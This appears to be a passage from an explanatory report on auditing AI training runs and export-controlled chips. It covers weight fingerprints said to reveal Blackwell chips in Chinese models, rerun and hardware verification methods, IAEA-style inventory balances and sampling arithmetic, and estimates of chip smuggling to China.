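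If exact matching fails, the auditor can accept differences up to a set tolerance. A developer can hide a slight change in every segment if the tolerance is too generous, but making it too strict leads the auditor to accuse honest developers. The best policy is probably for the auditor and developer to agree on the chips, software and order of operations before the run, then both test a few segments in the first week. If they wait until the end, the auditor could be left with a month of snapshots that nobody can reproduce.

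### The claim that weights reveal the chip

Most developers have never kept records for such an audit, but some have published their weights. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that published weights can reveal the type of chip that created them. His account, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, covers six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. It finds that all six match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China, and that earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

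The method looks for traces of the random starting weights. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) documents that PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, generates these weights on GPUs with an algorithm called Philox. The GPU divides the job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) it has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives an example from the report in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same random numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

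Training overwrites most of these numbers, but some remain, such as those in the rows for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that would reproduce the remaining numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists the layouts as 132 SMs for Hopper chips, 148 for Blackwell's B series and 152 for its GB series. The method can't distinguish chips with the same layout, such as the B200 and B300.

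The strongest result is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a physical B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows of weights and an H100 reproduced none. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that for the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Kasanmascheff adds that changing the seed by one broke the matches. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* describes a further test in which the method's results matched the developers' public statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed.

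An AMD chip, the MI300X, can produce the same layouts with about half of its processing units switched off. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash using other details of the numbers, and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Either explanation would involve a restricted chip, since the MI300X is restricted too.

The claim should count as unverified for now, because nobody has published a full independent repeat of the tests on physical GPUs. The results are detailed enough that an outsider with the right chips could check some of them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, relays DePue's statement that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the findings. Both companies compete with the four developers. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis that found data for only five sets of weights in the public code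 repository, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro missing. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the named companies in the sources it reviewed.

In a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), DePue claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the labs had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. In his report, he wrote more cautiously that the fingerprint "supports, without proving," the inference that the same chips did the training. The report's wording is better because a developer can generate starting weights on one GPU in a few minutes and train the model on thousands of others.

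The traces can also outlast the training run they came from. Financial Express notes that most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code are from the Hopper era, but a small part of them matches a B200 or B300 chip. An auditor who examined only the older weights would miss the newer hardware.

### What such a trace could prove

Even a confirmed match wouldn't show where the chips were or who owned them. They could have been in an offshore data centre, as Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. As far as Tom's Hardware could tell at the time, it was not illegal for Chinese companies to rent Blackwell chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had separately claimed that Moonshot both acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell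 chips for training Kimi K3*. Kimi K3's fingerprint is consistent with training on either the acquired servers or the ones in Thailand.

Estimates of the number of chips are weaker still. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 Blackwell GPUs for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. These figures come from working the accounting formula backwards, from model size and the amount of data to the number of chips. If actual utilisation was half the assumed rate, the estimates should double. The Vanguard reports that the people who made these estimates are not confident in them.

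Now that developers know about the traces, they can probably remove them easily. They could generate the starting weights on an ordinary processor, or replace the unused rows with new random numbers before publishing the model. The absence of a trace in next year's models would therefore be weak evidence about which chips were used. An earlier Reuters report, relayed in The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, cited a senior US official who expected DeepSeek to scrub technical signs of American chips, but if DePue is right about V4-Flash, DeepSeek missed at least one of them.

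The technique may be more useful when the developer cooperates. An auditor who has the seed and the first snapshot can regenerate all the starting weights on the declared type of chip and check whether they match the snapshot. This avoids searching trillions of combinations for a few surviving rows.

### Letting an auditor in without giving the model away

A rerun requires the weights, the training data and the code, which developers most want to protect. A commercial auditor could work on the developer's premises, with no outgoing connection, and take away only a list of which segments matched. The auditor would need to control the computers used for the rerun, because otherwise the developer could easily run a program that reports a match every time.

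Rival governments would find this arrangement harder to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes rerunning the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak it, but says this would be difficult to achieve. Nvidia's newer chips can also run code in a protected area that both sides approve and neither can look into. The same paper warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

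Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would save parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Data-centre owners may be reluctant to install a device that could destroy a $25,000 chip by mistake.

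Some checks reveal less because they don't involve the model. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry enough data to answer users' questions in text, but too little for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. This could show that a large training run was impractical, but not what the chips were used for.

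The electric current that a GPU draws could also help to confirm a declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines this check with complete reference measurements and with incomplete or corrupt ones. The difference matters because a developer that supplies its own reference could label measurements of a forbidden job as those of a permitted one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that power measurements alone would be difficult to use against a government that is trying to cheat. It describes them as more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, so that they can make their own correctly labelled measurements.

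According to the same paper, most of these methods still need years of research. Treaty designers seem to rely on them only in part. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include cryptographic proofs of training and three include reruns, while seven include on-site inspectors. Where inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that they switch the hardware off and check that it stays off. That would work, but it would be very expensive if the verification had failed only because of a rounding error.

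A hospital buying a model can require training snapshots, logs and a rerun by an independent auditor in its contract, without waiting for methods rigorous enough to verify a treaty. It has to ask for these before training starts, because nobody can reconstruct missing snapshots afterwards.

### Runs and chips that nobody declared

All these checks start from a developer's declaration, and often the developer hasn't made one, so an auditor has nothing to compare the chips against. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined documents for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform as of early May 2026. Press reports had widely described DeepSeek as training on Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, but DeepSeek hadn't disclosed this in its model descriptions or technical reports.

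A developer could also declare one run honestly and carry out another somewhere else. If 3,000 unregistered H100s in a second building train a secret model, the declared run on the 10,000 in Kuala Lumpur will still pass the accounting check and every rerun. Auditors would learn of the second run only if the developer released the model, an employee reported it, or somebody found the building. Accounting can expose undeclared chips only when they contribute to the declared model, as in the run that would have needed 4,000 chips to work at 88% of their peak.

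A rerun also doesn't show how the declared chips reached the data centre. An H100 performs the same arithmetic whether its owner bought it from Dell or from a smuggler who mislabelled it as an adapter. A developer could truthfully report the number of chips, the hours and the data without knowing that the servers it rents were supposed to be in another country. Finding that out would require checking serial numbers against the original seller's records.

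## Reconciling the counts and choosing how many chips to check

An auditor may end up with a chip register, a seller's shipping record, a data centre's log and an inspector's count, and these seldom agree exactly. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with it by drawing up a material balance for the uranium or plutonium at each site. It adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and recorded losses, and compares the result with what is physically there. The difference is called material unaccounted for.

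Suppose the Malaysian data centre starts the year with 1,200 servers, receives 150, lawfully sells 90 and scraps 10. At the end of the year, an inspector counts 1,175:

1,200 + 150 − 90 − 10 − 1,175 = 75

The data centre should have 1,250 servers, and 75 of them, or 6%, are unaccounted for. A negative result would mean the data centre has more servers than its records explain, perhaps because it borrowed some for the day. The closing count becomes next year's opening stock, so a false count this year makes next year's balance wrong too.

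A balance for each company isn't enough. In this version of the order, the servers go from the builder to a reseller and then to the data centre:

| Holder | Opening stock | Built or received | Sent on | Should hold | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server builder | 400 | 1,100 | 1,250 | 250 | 250 |
| Reseller | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centre | 0 | 1,175 | 0 | 1,175 | 1,175 |

Each company's figures add up, even though 75 servers disappeared between the reseller and the data centre. To catch nuclear material that disappears this way, the IAEA also matches each shipment with a receipt, and twice a year it tells governments which shipments don't match. A chip auditor should match serial numbers as well as totals, because a data centre could replace 75 H100 servers with 75 older ones without changing the count.

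The auditor can also check how much data the developer used, even though data has no stock to count. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the files in its manifests come to only 14.2 trillion after counting repeats, the developer has to explain where the other 800 billion came from.

### Gaps that come from measurement

Servers can be counted individually, so the balance should be exactly zero. The IAEA applies the same rule to nuclear material stored as countable items and treats any nonzero balance as a problem to investigate, though the cause may be an accounting mistake.

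Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. The IAEA expects a typical error, or standard deviation, of 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate waste store. At a plant that reprocesses 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1% is 8 kilograms, which is the amount at which the IAEA says it can't exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive.

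Inspectors therefore need to decide how large a gap must be before they raise an alarm. If they allow two standard deviations in either direction, about 4.6% of honest balances will set off a false alarm, compared with 0.27% if they allow three. For 200 honest sites with one balance a year, the wider margin reduces false alarms from nine a year to about one every two years. But it also lets a thief take more without setting off an alarm, and the IAEA warns that someone may deliberately take an amount small enough to pass for measurement error.

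The auditor has to estimate computing power from meters, so in this respect it is more like plutonium than servers. In the earlier example, the data centre's racks used 6.9 million kilowatt-hours in a month. If the meters and the assumed power figures have a combined standard deviation of 2%, that is 138,000 kilowatt-hours, which is the extra energy 32 servers use by working all month instead of sitting idle. With a margin of three standard deviations, the smallest amount of unbilled work the auditor could detect is 96 servers' worth. BIS's threshold for Chinese tenants is 95 servers, so the auditor would need better meters or the allocation logs to detect unbilled work at that threshold.

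### How much loss an audit should be able to find

The IAEA sets goals for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon, rather than trying to detect every possible loss, which would require checking everything. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The timing depends on how long it would take to turn the material into parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

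Nobody has agreed on equivalent goals for chips. BIS's 95-server threshold is one candidate, although BIS set it for remote access rather than theft. The time limit could depend on how long a smuggler would need to train a worrying model. Running at 40% of peak speed, the 600 H100s in the 75 missing servers could match DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute in about five months. A yearly count might therefore come too late to prevent the training run, while a count every three months would probably leave time to act.

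A smuggler could also take a few servers at a time. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up. Taking eight servers from each of 12 data centres would yield 96, which exceeds the threshold even though no single site loses very many.

### How many servers to check

The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is:

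n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing, and β is the acceptable chance of failing to pick any of the missing ones. For the Malaysian data centre, with 75 of 1,250 servers missing and β at 5%:

1,250 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) ≈ 49

So 49 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. The table shows how the number changes.

| Situation | Random checks for a 95% chance |
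|---|---|
| 75 of 1,250 missing | 49 |
| 75 of 1,250 replaced by replicas that pass half the checks | 99 |
| 8 of 1,250 missing | 391 |
| 750 of 12,500 missing | 50 |
| 75 of 12,500 missing | 490 |

To detect the same missing share, an auditor needs to check about the same number of chips in a large data centre as in a small one, but detecting a fixed number of missing chips requires checking many more in the large one. This supports Belfield's case for random audits, but only for large diversions.

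The figure for replicas assumes each check has a 3% chance of success instead of 6%. In the IAEA's terms, an inspector has to select a bad item and also recognise it. If the inspector only reads stickers, and every replica has a convincing sticker, even checking all 1,250 servers will find no replicas, so a better test would help more than a larger sample.

The formula also assumes all servers are alike. Nuclear inspectors make similar simplifications, and *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* lists equal diversion and constant mass among the basic assumptions. A smuggler who wants 600 GPUs might take one from each of 600 servers and leave the cases in place. An inspector who opens five random servers would then have a 96% chance of finding an empty slot, but one who only reads the numbers on the cases would find nothing wrong.

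If the smuggler takes eight servers from each of 12 sites, an auditor needs 391 checks per site, or 4,692 in total, to have a 95% chance of finding the loss at each site. But if the sites are connected, for example because they belong to the same company, finding one missing server at any of them may be enough. That takes only 39 checks per site, or 468 in total.

An inspector who finds every server in a sample should also state how large a loss that result rules out. Finding all 49 servers in a sample rules out a loss of 75 or more with 95% confidence, but a loss of 20 would still go undetected about 45% of the time.

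### Six checks on paper or one at the data centre

The same kind of arithmetic can help an auditor choose between checking documents at every handoff and visiting the data centre. Suppose a diversion has to get past six handoffs, and the check at each one catches 20% of diversions. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is:

1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%

Six independent checks that each catch 20% of smugglers would together catch about 74%, which is quite good for weak checks. But the checks may not be independent. If a smuggler prepares one forged file that satisfies every company on the route, the later checks add nothing to the first, and all six together still catch only 20%. If half of smugglers can produce such a file, the overall rate is 47%.

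The total also depends on the catch rate at each handoff, falling to 47% if independent checks catch only 10% each and rising to 95% if they catch 40% each. Nobody has measured these rates for chips, so 20% is only an illustration. In practice, I would worry more about whether the checks are independent, because a shipment's papers often come from the same seller or forwarder.

Checking more records also produces more false alarms. If 0.5% of the entries at each handoff contain an innocent mistake, checking all six handoffs would flag about 3% of the servers, or 37 of the 1,250, while checking one would flag about six servers. If each takes four hours to clear, that means roughly 150 hours of work for six checks and 25 for one. A small theft would also be harder to spot, because eight stolen servers would be mixed in with 37 clerical errors.

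The auditor could investigate only servers with problems at two or more handoffs. On the same assumptions, false alarms would fall from 37 to fewer than one, but the share of diversions caught would fall from 74% to 34%.

At the data centre, 23 random checks would match the 74% catch rate if 75 servers were missing. If only eight were missing, it would take 193 checks. Both figures assume that the inspector's test works and that the list of servers is right. A false list can make the visit fail, just as one forged file can make the six paper checks fail.

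Adding a paper check to a visit raises the chance of detection only slightly. If a visit catches 95% of diversions and a paper check independently catches 20%, the two together catch 96%. The papers are mainly useful for supplying the inspector's list and tracing any losses.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All these figures assume that the missing servers were on the list. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq relied on a similar assumption. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, explains that the agency's role before 1991 was to verify the nuclear material and installations that a country declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without being caught, and did much of the work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear research centre.

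After the Gulf War, the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty sites in Iraq, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, Baute said that most of Tuwaitha's buildings were not under inspection. Inspectors visited the buildings that were under inspection every April and November, so Iraq could use them for something else between visits.

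An inspectorate can meet its own targets and still miss violations. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, looks at four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection in all of them. It detected violations only in North Korea. Baute argues that Iraq was not simply the agency's failure, because the whole international community had accepted a system that didn't look for undeclared work.

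In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to verify that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. Inspectors began to look at a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of judging each facility separately, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains. In 1997, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that adopt it.

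For chips, checking correctness means finding out whether the 1,250 listed servers are in the data centre, and checking completeness means finding out whether the company has any others. Sampling the list can't reveal unlisted servers, however large the sample, so the auditor needs outside evidence, such as sellers' totals, electricity use or a tip from an employee. In Iraq, Baute found that satellite images helped inspectors prepare but were far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was taking place, and purchase records had the same limitation.

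Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become infeasible before the other parts of an agreement do. As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, inspectors have to find smaller sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But if inspectors can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

Inspectors with enough access can also establish that something probably isn't there. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites by March 2003. They reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and later investigations supported that finding.

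### How many chips smugglers have taken

A worldwide balance for AI chips has large gaps, since Epoch AI could match only 78% of the leading chips to an owner and 15% to a site. The 22% without a matched owner is not an estimate of smuggling, because many of those chips probably belong to small, honest companies.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not computing power rented abroad.

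Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000.

The assumed detection rate affects this estimate the most. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%. Its main text gives the 90% range as 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives it as 10% to 60%. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. A detection rate of 25% would imply that 600,000 were smuggled in total. A rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000.

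Epoch AI bases the detection rate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but neither comparison involves chips, and the 25% is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

The second method starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers. It generally assumes that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. That range is so wide that a few big sellers can account for most of the total. This method gives a median of about 700,000, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

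The two results are encouragingly close, but they aren't fully independent, since several cases appear in both. Epoch AI also explains that averaging the two sets of simulations raises the combined median and narrows the interval. The narrower interval may therefore make the estimate look more certain than it is.

There are two other main estimates. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended their work to 2025 and estimated a two-year total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

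The gap between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is smaller in number of chips (378,000 against 466,000) than in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models. Agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its black-market estimate on the CNAS method, so a mistake in the CNAS assumptions could affect all three.

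Grunewald relays a later, unproven claim from two people who know a Megaspeed executive that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the claim is true and the shipments are mostly separate from the cases Epoch AI counted, then either the total is higher than Epoch AI estimated or investigators have now found a larger share of it.

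Jensen Huang of Nvidia insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, as Grunewald recounts, though he now accepts that some has taken place. He would have had much stronger evidence against large-scale diversion in Southeast Asia if Nvidia had checked 3,000 chips chosen at random from all those it sold there and found every one. Nvidia could then have said with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% were missing.

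### What to check before calling a gap diversion

The IAEA warns that an anomaly such as a broken seal doesn't necessarily mean anyone has removed material. The same caution applies to the 75 missing servers. The auditor should first prevent the evidence from changing, for example by sealing the uncounted racks so that nobody can bring in borrowed servers overnight.

The easiest explanations for a mismatch to check are clerical. The ledger may close on 31 December and the inspector may count on 4 January, with a delivery in between. Someone may have mistyped a serial number or entered a server twice. A second person should repeat the count from the original delivery notes, because a spreadsheet made from the ledger will contain the same mistakes.

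Repairs probably don't explain all the missing servers, which hold 600 GPUs. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, that many failures would take more than 13 years. Repairs could easily explain one missing server, though. If five of the 1,250 servers are away at a workshop, a sample of 49 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 391 has an 85% chance. The auditor should get the workshop's own list of the servers it holds before drawing the sample.

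The company may also have moved servers to another site, lent them to a customer or lawfully sold them, and not updated the ledger. The auditor should be able to test each explanation. If the company says 40 servers are in a warehouse, someone should go there and have a few of the servers sign a random number. If it says it sold them, the buyer should be able to produce the serial numbers and a record of the payment.

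Scrap records need particular care, because a dishonest company can make its inventory balance by writing off as many servers as it has sold. The IAEA watches for this with nuclear waste and other recorded losses. An auditor should ask for evidence of destruction, and be suspicious if the company recorded the losses only after the inspector announced the count.

It also helps to look at earlier balances, because honest mistakes should sometimes produce an apparent surplus as well as a shortage. If a data centre is eight servers short every quarter for two years, it has lost 64, and the auditor should investigate even if each gap had a plausible excuse. Unexplained results should stay in the record, since dropping them would make the next one look more unusual than it is.

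The company needs a deadline, perhaps two weeks for documents and another two for a second visit. Without one, it could keep offering new explanations while the missing chips are used to finish a training run. BIS could hold back new deliveries until the dispute is settled, which would do an honest company relatively little harm if that happens quickly.

If the gap remains, the auditor should report 75 servers as unaccounted for and list the explanations that failed to account for the gap. To call the gap diversion, the auditor needs evidence of where the servers went, such as a reply from one of their chips in another country, a payment from an undisclosed buyer or a waybill for onward shipment. The roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first Megaspeed audit were unaccounted for in this sense. Avellar and Grunewald likewise want an investigation to confirm a violation before the government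 takes enforcement action.
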